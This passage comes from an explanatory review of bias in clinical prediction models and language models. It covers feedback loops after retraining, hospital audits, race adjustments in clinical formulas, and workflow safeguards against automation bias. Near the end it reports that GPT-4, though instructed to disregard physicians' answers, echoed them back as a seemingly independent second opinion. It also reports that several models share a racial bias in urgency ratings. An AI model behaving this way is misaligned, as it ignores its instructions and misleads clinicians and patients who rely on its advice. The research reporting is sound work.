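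The best measurement comes from CHARTwatch, which has warned staff about deteriorating patients at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed. Of the effective intervention rates the researchers simulated, 10% came closest to what they observed.

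The Toronto researchers then simulated retraining. The effect on AUC was below 2% at any single update, but the effects added up over time. The single-update effect was much smaller than the fall of almost 10% in the intensive-care simulation, even though the Toronto alerts were more often effective. The two studies used different models and patients, so the size of the effect probably depends heavily on the setting. A small change in AUC could also hide a larger rise in false alarms, as it did in the Boston simulation.

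The Toronto hospital's alerts do not appear to have been less sensitive for disadvantaged patients. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, a summary of a separate 2025 study of CHARTwatch, describes the system's sensitivity as equitable across groups. That study also found no group differences in deaths or transfers to intensive care, but it did not examine what retraining would do.

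Good evidence from outside simulation shows that developers update clinical models and that alerts change care. The observations in Toronto suggest that alerts also change some of the outcomes a later model would learn from. None of these studies followed a working model through retraining and found that a disparity had grown as a result, so the evidence for that step still comes from simulation and inference.

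### Dropping the affected patients

One remedy is to leave out patients whose labels the model may have changed. George Adam and colleagues tried three versions. Dropping every new patient the model had flagged worked best, and came close to an ideal correction that removed only the false labels. Randomly dropping recorded deaths until their share returned to its original level worked nearly as well. The most sophisticated method, dropping the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident, worked worst.

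However, dropping flagged patients improved AUC in these records even when there was no feedback, so part of the benefit may be specific to this data. In the intensive-care simulation by Vaid and colleagues, dropping patients whose care the model had influenced did not fully restore performance.

It also removes many of the sickest patients. In the example with two groups, suppose the model flags 80 of the 100 true cases in each group, along with its false alarms. Dropping everyone it flagged leaves 20 cases among 830 patients in group A and 20 among 740 in group B. The recorded rates are 2.4% and 2.7%, close to each other but far below the true 10%. Group B also ends up with less data, because its additional false alarms mean it loses 260 patients while group A loses 170.

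Colacci and colleagues dropped from the retraining data only patients who had an alert and then stayed well, because the alert might have saved them. They found that this may help. But it also removes patients whose alerts were false alarms, so a model could lose the examples that would teach it to stop flagging similar patients.

### Recording what clinicians did

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record whether a clinician acted on each prediction, and say hospitals should stop using a model until they can. Without this record, developers may have to exclude every patient who had an alert when retraining the model. They could exclude far fewer if they knew which predictions had changed anyone's care.

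If clinicians' actions are recorded, developers can also keep these patients in the training data and add the intervention as a model input. In the simulations, models tended to rely too heavily on this input and performed worse on new patients. Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the alert, so if a patient received antibiotics after an alert and recovered, nobody knows whether the alert was correct.

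For SPARRA, Liley and colleagues suggest giving doctors the higher of the scores from versions 3 and 4. A patient whom version 3 rated as high-risk would keep that rating even if successful care had led version 4 to underestimate the risk. This would slightly reduce accuracy and calibration. The method protects against underestimated risk, but if version 3 had overestimated one group's risk, the method would preserve that error.

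Not retraining a model is sometimes reasonable. A version of SPARRA trained on data up to May 2014 predicted admissions about equally well three years later, as long as the researchers gave it patients' current information. But the children's emergency model became less well calibrated without retraining.

He and colleagues tested training text and image generators on a mixture of real and artificial data. When 50% of the X-rays were real, the share of men in the fourth round was 52.6%, close to the original 53%. Adding more artificial images instead raised it to 74.2%. They also recommend permanent tags on AI-generated content in medical records so that developers can limit how much of it they use. Tags would not identify a human-written note that repeats an AI system's mistake.

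### Testing for a feedback loop

A model looks more sensitive when its false alarms come true, so George Adam and colleagues propose treating a sudden rise in sensitivity as a possible sign of a feedback loop. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 of 100 deaths before it is introduced. If 180 false alarms then become deaths, it appears to have predicted 250 of 280, or 89%.

The test can detect the loop too late. In a simulation with 100 training patients and an initial false positive rate of 20%, it needed only 30 new patients, but by then the rate had reached 45.6%. With 1,000 training patients, it needed 20 new patients, and the rate had not risen. When the initial rate was 5%, it needed 440 new patients.

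It would also miss successful prevention, which makes a model look less sensitive. If staff save 14 of the 70 patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, the records will contain 56 correct predictions among 86 deaths, a sensitivity of 65%. When both effects occur together, they can cancel out.

*Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* (Feng et al., 2024) presents a method that accounts for treatment. It checks the model's performance among patients with similar recorded features, adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It works only if treated and untreated patients with the same features are comparable, or if any hidden difference between them stays constant. Unequal care can violate both conditions, for example if doctors begin to treat one group more readily for reasons not in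 the records.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also examined how trusting a model too much can delay noticing that its performance has declined. One likely reason is that if doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, there are few untreated patients whose outcomes could show that it was wrong.

Running a new randomised trial after every update would avoid many of these problems but be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which researchers can use data from an earlier trial to estimate an updated model's effect on patients, or at least put bounds on it.

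Ötles and colleagues point out that even when an update improves a model's average accuracy, the new version may make mistakes in cases where clinicians had learned to rely on the old one. Of the patient pairs that the old model ranked correctly, they measure the share that the new model also ranks correctly. In tests on intensive-care records, they raised this share by about two percentage points without reducing AUC. Because the measure includes only pairs the old model ranked correctly, a new version does not score higher for keeping the old one's mistakes.

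## How can an audit find and correct the bias?

An audit is a planned search for a model's errors, their causes and the harm they could do. Developers can audit their own models, and hospitals can audit the models they buy. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for both. Its main example is a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The model was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but in 50% of cases where the patient had abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease.

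If such patients made up 1% of the total, they would account for a fifth of all the errors. Correcting all of them would lower the overall error rate only to 2%, so the overall rate would hardly reveal the problem. The same is true when a model performs poorly for a small racial group.

### What the software is for

Auditors start by writing down the model's intended use. The hip model is meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone, after which the hospital admits the patient to the orthopaedic team and orders more scans if necessary. Auditors then check whether staff use it that way. Challen and colleagues also ask whether a system is working in the diagnostic setting it was trained for. They thought a skin cancer model trained on photographs of biopsied growths might do worse at screening the general population.

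Next, auditors list what could go wrong and rank the risks. In the hip audit, each risk got a score from 1 to 4 for severity and another for frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. Liu and colleagues use the combined score only to decide what to investigate first, and warn against treating a low score as proof of safety. A failure that affects a small group will score low on frequency even if those patients face it at almost every visit. Scoring frequency within each group would avoid this.

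The audit should cover the whole system that staff use, because language models working as a team can widen a gap that was smaller in their individual answers.

### Whether the label is right

Challen and colleagues ask whether the labels record a concrete outcome or a clinician's opinion. The answer affects the rest of the audit, because auditors usually count errors by comparing the model's output with the label. Auditors who checked the care-management model against its cost label, for example, would have found almost no bias. Auditors can check a label by having experts re-examine a sample of cases from each group, or by comparing how often doctors tested patients in each group who had the same signs.

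A better label can also reveal illness that the usual measures miss. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists, so doctors might conclude that the cause lies outside the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays, using patients' reported pain as the label instead of a radiologist's arthritis grade.

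Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's scores accounted for 43%. Suppose Black patients' average pain score is 10 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade, the gap would still be about 9 points, but among patients with the same model score, it would be just under 6. So the X-rays contain signs associated with pain that the standard grades leave out, and surgeons who rely on those grades to decide who gets a new knee may pass over patients in real pain. The study did not test whether these patients would benefit from surgery.

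### Who is in the data

Auditors need to know which patients the model learned from and which patients its developers tested it on. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), presents 29 recommendations known as STANDING Together, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Among other things, people who compile a dataset should state:

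- which groups it contains, which are missing and why;
- whether patients reported their own race or someone else assigned it;
- how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say";
- whether anyone merged smaller groups into larger ones;
- who chose the labels, and which labels are at high risk of bias.

These recommendations rely on disclosure. Compilers of a dataset with serious gaps can still follow them by describing the gaps, and developers then have to decide whether the data are good enough for their purpose.

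Errors in recorded race can make a biased model look fairer. Suppose a model catches 80% of 900 infected patients in group A and 60% of 100 infected patients in group B. Staff have recorded 20 of the group B patients as group A, and 45 of the group A patients as group B. If these errors are unrelated to whether the model catches a patient's infection, an auditor will calculate a sensitivity of about 79.5% for group A and 67.2% for group B. The gap will appear to be about 12 percentage points when it is really 20.

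Merging groups can hide a gap between them. If a model catches 85% of cases in one community and 65% in another of the same size, its rate for a combined category such as "Asian" or "other" will be 75%. Leaving out patients whose race is unknown is also risky, because they may differ from other patients. Alderman and colleagues recommend checking whether these patients' data have different faults from the rest of the data.

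Collecting more detail can be dangerous, however. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only totals in such cases. That protects patients, but an auditor cannot compare a model's errors across groups without knowing each patient's group.

### Which errors to compare

Alderman and colleagues recommend choosing the groups before testing the model, with help from published evidence, clinical experts and people with relevant experience as patients. Developers should then search other groups for unexpected gaps.

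Auditors also have to choose a measure, because an imperfect model cannot score equally on every measure across groups with different disease rates, as Paulus and Kent's example showed. The hypothetical model below has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
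| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 47% | 67% |

Error rates are equal, but a flag is less reliable in group A. The last row is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is tied to the error rates by this equation:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (ill patients ÷ healthy patients) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Group A has one ill patient for every nine healthy ones, and group B has one for every four. If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups, group B's false positive rate must therefore be 2.25 times group A's. Lowering group B's PPV to 47% without changing its sensitivity would mean flagging 22.5% of its healthy patients (180 of 800) instead of 10%. Another common standard, flagging the same share of each group, ignores that group B has twice as many ill patients.

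The best measure depends on what happens after the model flags a patient. If a flag leads to a blood culture, the worst mistake is to miss an infection, so auditors should look at sensitivity first. If a flag leads staff to call hospital guards, false positives matter more. Auditors should also question the recorded disease rates, which unequal testing can distort.

Developers can adjust a model to make it more equal between groups on a chosen measure. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such methods, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid. They ask developers who use these methods to report their aims and any decision thresholds that differ between groups.

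### Why small groups defeat audits

An audit estimates sensitivity from the ill patients in its sample, so the estimate can be far off when there are few of them. With *n* true cases and a sensitivity of *s*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). The table gives the margin for a sensitivity of 80%. The last column assumes that 5% of patients have the disease and that the group makes up 10% of the hospital's patients.

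| True cases in the group | 95% margin, in percentage points | Hospital patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 | 5,000 |
| 50 | ±11 | 10,000 |
| 250 | ±5 | 50,000 |
| 500 | ±3.5 | 100,000 |

Liu and colleagues cite an example from Ting and colleagues, who tested a model for diabetic eye disease on ten sets of patients. Its sensitivity was 98.7% in a large set from Guangdong (confidence interval 97.7% to 99.3%) and 94.4% in a much smaller set from Beijing (72.7% to 99.9%). The model may have caught nearly all the Beijing patients who needed a specialist, or missed about a quarter of them.

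Auditors can easily mistake a failure to detect a gap between groups for evidence that none exists. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases in group A and 72% in group B, and the audit includes 500 cases from A and 50 from B. A standard statistical test would miss this gap about three times out of four.

An audit that checks many groups can find differences that are due to chance. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and the model is equally good for everyone, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Liu and colleagues recommend treating subgroup results as leads and confirming them in a larger sample.

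Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller, but checking one characteristic at a time can miss a gap entirely. In this invented example, each cell shows the model's sensitivity for 100 ill patients.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Black | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An auditor who compared men with women, and then Black patients with white patients, would find a sensitivity of 80% in all four groups. The auditor would have to split patients by race and sex together to find that the model misses 30% of cases in Black women and 10% in white women.

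### What the failures have in common

Auditors also check each error and look for shared features. This is how the hip audit found the patients with abnormal bones. Nobody had labelled these patients beforehand, so the auditor had to label every abnormal hip in the data to calculate the 50% error rate.

An audit that compares results by what the images show can find causes of bias that a table of results by race would miss. A model for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on images without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse for patients who had not yet been treated. If one group's X-rays more often come from before treatment, the model will do worse for that group, even if the disease looks the same in those patients as in everyone else.

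Auditors can also change the input on purpose. DeGrave and colleagues did this with a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and showed that the position of a patient's shoulders and the left and right markers on the image could each mislead it. Counterfactual tests of language models work the same way.

Hospitals can do much of this auditing without access to the model's code. Liu and colleagues think hospitals would get most of the benefit from submitting new cases and seeing the outputs, and want developers to allow this. They consider access to the training data less important, because a model can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on new patients. A description of those data is more useful, since it can help auditors identify groups the model is likely to fail.

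Counting errors also doesn't show how much they hurt patients. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes how a Dutch team will evaluate a model that advises on blood cultures. Before deciding whether to use the model, the team will judge how severe the harm from its mistakes could have been. Two groups can have the same number of missed infections but suffer very different harm, for instance if one group's patients tend to arrive at hospital later in the illness.

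### What to do about a gap

Developers can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, give those cases more weight or change its threshold. The invented model at the start halved every score in group B, so lowering that group's threshold from 30% to 15% is enough to make it flag the same three rows in both groups. This works because the model ranks group B's patients correctly and the auditor knows who was infected. However, using separate thresholds means treating patients differently by group, which may be unlawful.

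A hospital that bought the model usually cannot alter it, but can require extra human checks, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. Excluding a group protects its patients from the model's errors, but may create what Liu and colleagues call a two-tier health system if the model helps everyone else.

Withdrawing a model can harm patients too, so an audit has to compare the model's errors with those of the staff who would work without it. If a model misses 20% of cases in one group and 10% in another, but doctors alone miss 30% in both, withdrawing it would remove the gap between the groups but increase missed cases in both. The comparison is often impossible because few hospitals measure their clinicians' accuracy. Liu and colleagues mention Britain's screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease as exceptions.

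### Does removing race help?

Removing race from a model's inputs may not correct its bias, because many models can work out race from other data. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays. When tested on images from other sources, the models had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Differences in body mass index, breast density and disease explained little of this performance. The experiment shows that the images contain information about race, but not that every diagnostic model uses it. Auditors need to know patients' race even if the model doesn't use it, so that they can compare its errors between racial groups.

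Whether removing race from a model's inputs helps depends on what race stands for in the data. In the hypothetical hospital that undertested group B, removing it would help if the model could no longer distinguish the groups using other inputs, because the recorded difference in risk was false. But a model needs information about skin tone to correct pulse oximeters' errors on darker skin.

The same dispute concerns older clinical formulas that openly adjust for race. One of these estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its 2009 version raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, adults generally start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate is 20 or below, or when they start dialysis. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment got 21 with it, and had to get sicker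 before the waiting time began. According to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

A race-free formula for estimating kidney function came out in 2021. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia have adopted it and dropped race adjustments from three other tools, for lung function, anaemia in pregnancy and vaginal birth after a caesarean. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list as a result. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Donated kidneys are scarce, so some other patients must now wait longer. The new order is fairer if the old one was wrong, but these figures cover only the patients who gained.

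A lower estimate of kidney function can also disadvantage a patient. Doctors reduce or avoid some drugs when the kidneys work poorly, so a formula that underestimates a Black patient's kidney function could lead to undertreatment. Pharmacy organisations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) nevertheless called in June for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

In heart disease, the adjustment works in the opposite direction. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a calculator that gives Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which may lead doctors to prescribe them statins more often. If the extra risk is real, removing race could leave some Black patients without statins they need, but if it isn't, keeping race means giving some of them statins they don't need.

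The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) lists lost precision among the objections that hospitals should expect when they remove race from a formula. It replies that individual care should rest on relevant, evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. This is persuasive where a better measurement than race exists. Where none does, removing race can make a formula less accurate for some patients, and only comparing errors by group will show which ones. Alderman and colleagues similarly distinguish the gene for sickle cell disease, which is more common in people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa, from the many associations between race and disease that come from poverty or discrimination.

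Changing a formula may not change decisions. When New York hospitals reviewed the calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, they found that staff hardly used it but that race still often influenced how they counselled patients, DiMe reports. Five of eight institutions that chose to change their lung tests were still planning the change in 2024. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the kidney formula five years after it appeared. Delays may arise partly because clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers share responsibility for such tools, which CHCF, a Californian health foundation, says makes coordinated action difficult. Even so, KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

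### Repeating the audit after deployment

A model that passes an audit can fail later. Challen and colleagues cite a study by Davis and colleagues in which a model for kidney injury gave more false positives as the condition became less common. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* recommends that hospitals test a model on their own patients before using it and monitor its accuracy afterwards.

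Monitoring is harder than the first audit because hospitals don't routinely establish the right answer for every patient. Liu and colleagues suggest using reports of harm and feedback from staff, but stress their limits. Such reports depend on someone noticing the error, which is least likely when an untreated patient goes home. The model may also have changed the outcomes used to judge it.

Liu and colleagues also describe "hard stop" thresholds, where the hospital agrees in advance on a minimum level of performance and stops using the model at once if it falls below it. This prevents people from explaining away a bad result, but it works poorly for small groups. If the minimum sensitivity is 70% in every group and the model's true sensitivity in one group is 65%, a check with 50 cases would still pass the model about 28% of the time by chance.

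### What hospitals manage to do

Most US hospitals now have models to audit. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% used AI in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% used models from their electronic health record supplier and 68% used models from other companies. Just over half had models of their own, though many of these were probably modified commercial products.

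Surveys suggest that only about half of hospitals test for bias. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 51.4% of hospitals had no procedure for assessing bias. In another survey, 56.9% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed it for bias and 70.7% for accuracy. A third survey found that 44% assessed bias locally.

The surveys asked different questions, so these figures do not show a trend. A "yes" may also be weak evidence that a hospital tests its models well. The national survey used in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive models had been evaluated on local data. The researchers counted a hospital as testing for bias if the answer was most or all. A hospital could meet that standard with a sample too small to reveal even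 a large gap.

It is also unsettled who should do the work and pay for it. Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to share it. They think hospitals will have to invest in training, because few people have all the clinical, statistical and computing skills an audit requires. Outside money has helped in New York, where CERCA, a coalition against race adjustment in clinical algorithms, raised more than $3 million for hospitals that serve many poor and uninsured patients. The money pays for studies of how such algorithms affect patients.

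Hospitals with the fewest resources have the most difficulty auditing AI. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals belonging to a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed predictive models themselves, so system hospitals are more likely to have staff who could test one. Small rural hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but about equally likely to use generative AI, for which a suitable test is often harder to design.

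*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) proposes different levels of effort for different hospitals, with a lighter version for small ones. It also offers a checklist to complete before buying a model, sample contract clauses and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as a variable.

A hospital with 5,000 patients a year would see about 25 cases in the group from the earlier table, too few to measure sensitivity to within 15 percentage points. The hospital could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same model. Before signing a contract, it could ask the vendor for results by group, with confidence intervals and the number of cases. Its staff could also review every serious illness the model missed. This review requires no minimum sample and may reveal a pattern that the vendor can test on more patients.

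## Which changes to clinical work help clinicians catch biased advice?

An audit can show that a model fails a group of patients, but until someone fixes or withdraws the model, clinicians must decide whether to follow its advice. Hospitals can change how and when clinicians receive that advice. Researchers have tested two such changes with clinicians using biased models. Clinicians followed the crisis hotline model less when it raised a flag instead of giving an instruction, while explanations did little to help clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure. Nearly all the evidence on other remedies comes from errors unrelated to the patient's group. It shows whether clinicians catch more mistakes in general, but they may not catch discriminatory ones as easily.

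### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

Selective prediction hides a model's less reliable predictions from clinicians, who are told to decide those cases alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's earlier trial. Clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, and a patient could need any combination of these.

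Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, based on real cases. They treated the first three alone and the other six with a model's help. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the model withheld a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the model had a prediction in that set.

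| Help from the model | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked alone, a statistically significant increase. The researchers did not directly test whether 55% accuracy was better than 50%.

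Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

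Selective prediction could create a disparity if a model defers more often for one group. Suppose it defers for 10% of the patients who need treatment in group A and 40% in group B. If deferral makes clinicians miss 11 more treatments in every 100 deferred cases, as in the experiment, that adds about one missed treatment per 100 patients who need treatment in group A and four in group B.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

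Jabbour and colleagues decided which predictions to withhold by checking them against the patients' known diagnoses. When a model is in clinical use, the diagnosis isn't known yet, so developers often rely on the model's own confidence instead. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) supports withholding uncertain predictions but warns that modern neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

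A model's confidence depends on how well a case fits the patterns it has learned, and it can be high even if the model has seen few similar patients. Suppose a model learned to recognise the Lyme disease rash from photographs of light skin. It then gets a photograph of a brownish rash on dark skin, finds none of the usual redness and puts the chance of Lyme disease at 2%. If the software withholds only predictions between 30% and 70%, the doctor will still see the 2% prediction. Challen and colleagues described the same danger in 2019, using the example of a system that confidently predicts a low risk of cancer for an unfamiliar kind of patient.

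Developers could also measure how much a new patient differs from those in the training data. That might catch the unfamiliar rash, but it wouldn't catch errors caused by false labels. In the invented hospital that undertested group B, the training data included plenty of group B patients, so a new one would not look unusual.

### A traffic light beside the advice

The team that ran the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan has since tested a way to make physicians more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also got a "nudge" in two parts, which the trial's registration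 on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains:

- The top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test cases, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- Each recommendation had a confidence rating and a coloured light. Three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour.

The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 55% would average 75% and turn the light red.

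Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is therefore fairly well supported but could be small. The nudge's two parts appeared together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The nudge needs only a few extra automated queries per case and no extra staff.

The light may work less well against discriminatory advice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so ChatGPT and the other models had a good chance of detecting them. Models are less likely to detect a bias they share. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested rated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical white patients, so models like these might fail to flag each other's biased advice and turn the light green. Software could instead repeat each query with the patient's race changed and warn the physician if the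 answer differed consistently. The trial did not test such a warning.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Hospitals can also require clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

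Radiologists reported a finding flagged by the AI 71% of the time when they saw the flag from the start, compared with 65% when they made their own judgment first. For findings on which experts usually agree, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small and come from few people. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on an average image, although the researchers had expected judging first to take longer.

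The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors were more willing to reconsider in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), in which five junior specialists diagnosed patients before seeing an AI system's suggestions. Each specialist corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes, though they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis.

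A larger trial found no clear advantage to either order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they judged first, compared with 75% without AI. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between the two orders, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took about a minute longer per case. GPT-4 scored at least as well as the physicians it helped, so its early influence usually helped them. The trial provides little evidence about advice that is often wrong.

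Everett and colleagues also found that physicians could influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who underestimates how ill a Black patient is could therefore get the same mistake back as an apparently independent second opinion. Software can prevent this by having the model answer before it receives the doctor's view.

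Another option is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person's own answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this outside medicine. Participants kept a correct answer 84% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when correct advice contradicted it. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who always saw the advice.

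None of these experiments used advice that discriminated against a group. Judging first may protect less against such advice over time, since the bias still grew when people judged first in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. But recording a first judgement lets a hospital see which decisions the advice changed, and patients may also prefer that physicians judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people trusted physicians less for using diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had made an independent assessment first.

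### Second readers and escalation

A second clinician helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 30% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But if both first see an AI system's output that wrongly labels some scans normal, they may overlook the same cancers, and the second reading will add little. The second reader should therefore work without the AI's output, although rereading 10,000 scans at three minutes each takes 500 hours.

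A hospital can save time by calling in a second clinician only when the first one disagrees with the model. If that happens in 5% of cases, the extra reading takes 25 hours. But a clinician who has accepted wrong advice no longer disagrees with it, so the hospital would have to compare the advice with a judgement the clinician recorded before seeing it. Even then, the hospital would miss patients whom both the clinician and the model wrongly consider healthy. Rereading a random sample of the cases both judged healthy, drawn from each patient group, could reveal some of these errors.

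Two people searching together may not do better than one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets, and working in pairs did not help. The pairs searched together, so the result may not apply to independent readings.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists use AI predictions. They concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the predictions can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few should go to a radiologist using AI. If an audit found that a model failed a certain group, a hospital could apply this by having clinicians assess those patients without the model.

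### Practice with a system that makes mistakes

The first Pakistan trial showed that general courses on AI are not enough. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends more specific practice, including simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice and a "time-out" to reconsider the diagnosis when the advice conflicts with bedside findings. It does not report a trial of either.

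Seeing an AI system fail once may not keep people alert for long, though the evidence comes from outside medicine and the numbers are small. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

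Repeated practice may work better. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the only method that helped people find rare targets was to include short periods in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms. Hospitals could similarly hold regular practice sessions with many known AI errors, but clinicians might then also reject more good advice.

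Feedback can change clinicians' habits in real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians whose software warned them about possible mistakes learned to avoid common ones before a warning appeared. Some clinicians, though, seemed to have stopped engaging with the software. The warnings also covered only the clinicians' own mistakes, so they did not teach clinicians to catch errors in the software's advice.

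A course that prepares clinicians for discriminatory advice would have to show them a pattern across many patients, or the same patient described twice with only a trait such as race or sex changed. Clinicians also need practice without AI because, as Challen pointed out in 2019, people who train with decision support may never learn to work without it.

### Counting overrides by patient group

If a hospital records clinicians' overrides along with each patient's group, it can look for patterns that no single clinician would see. Like acceptance rates, however, override rates can mislead, as in this invented hospital:

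| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 6 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 8 |
| Override rate | 7% | 7% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 60% | 20% |

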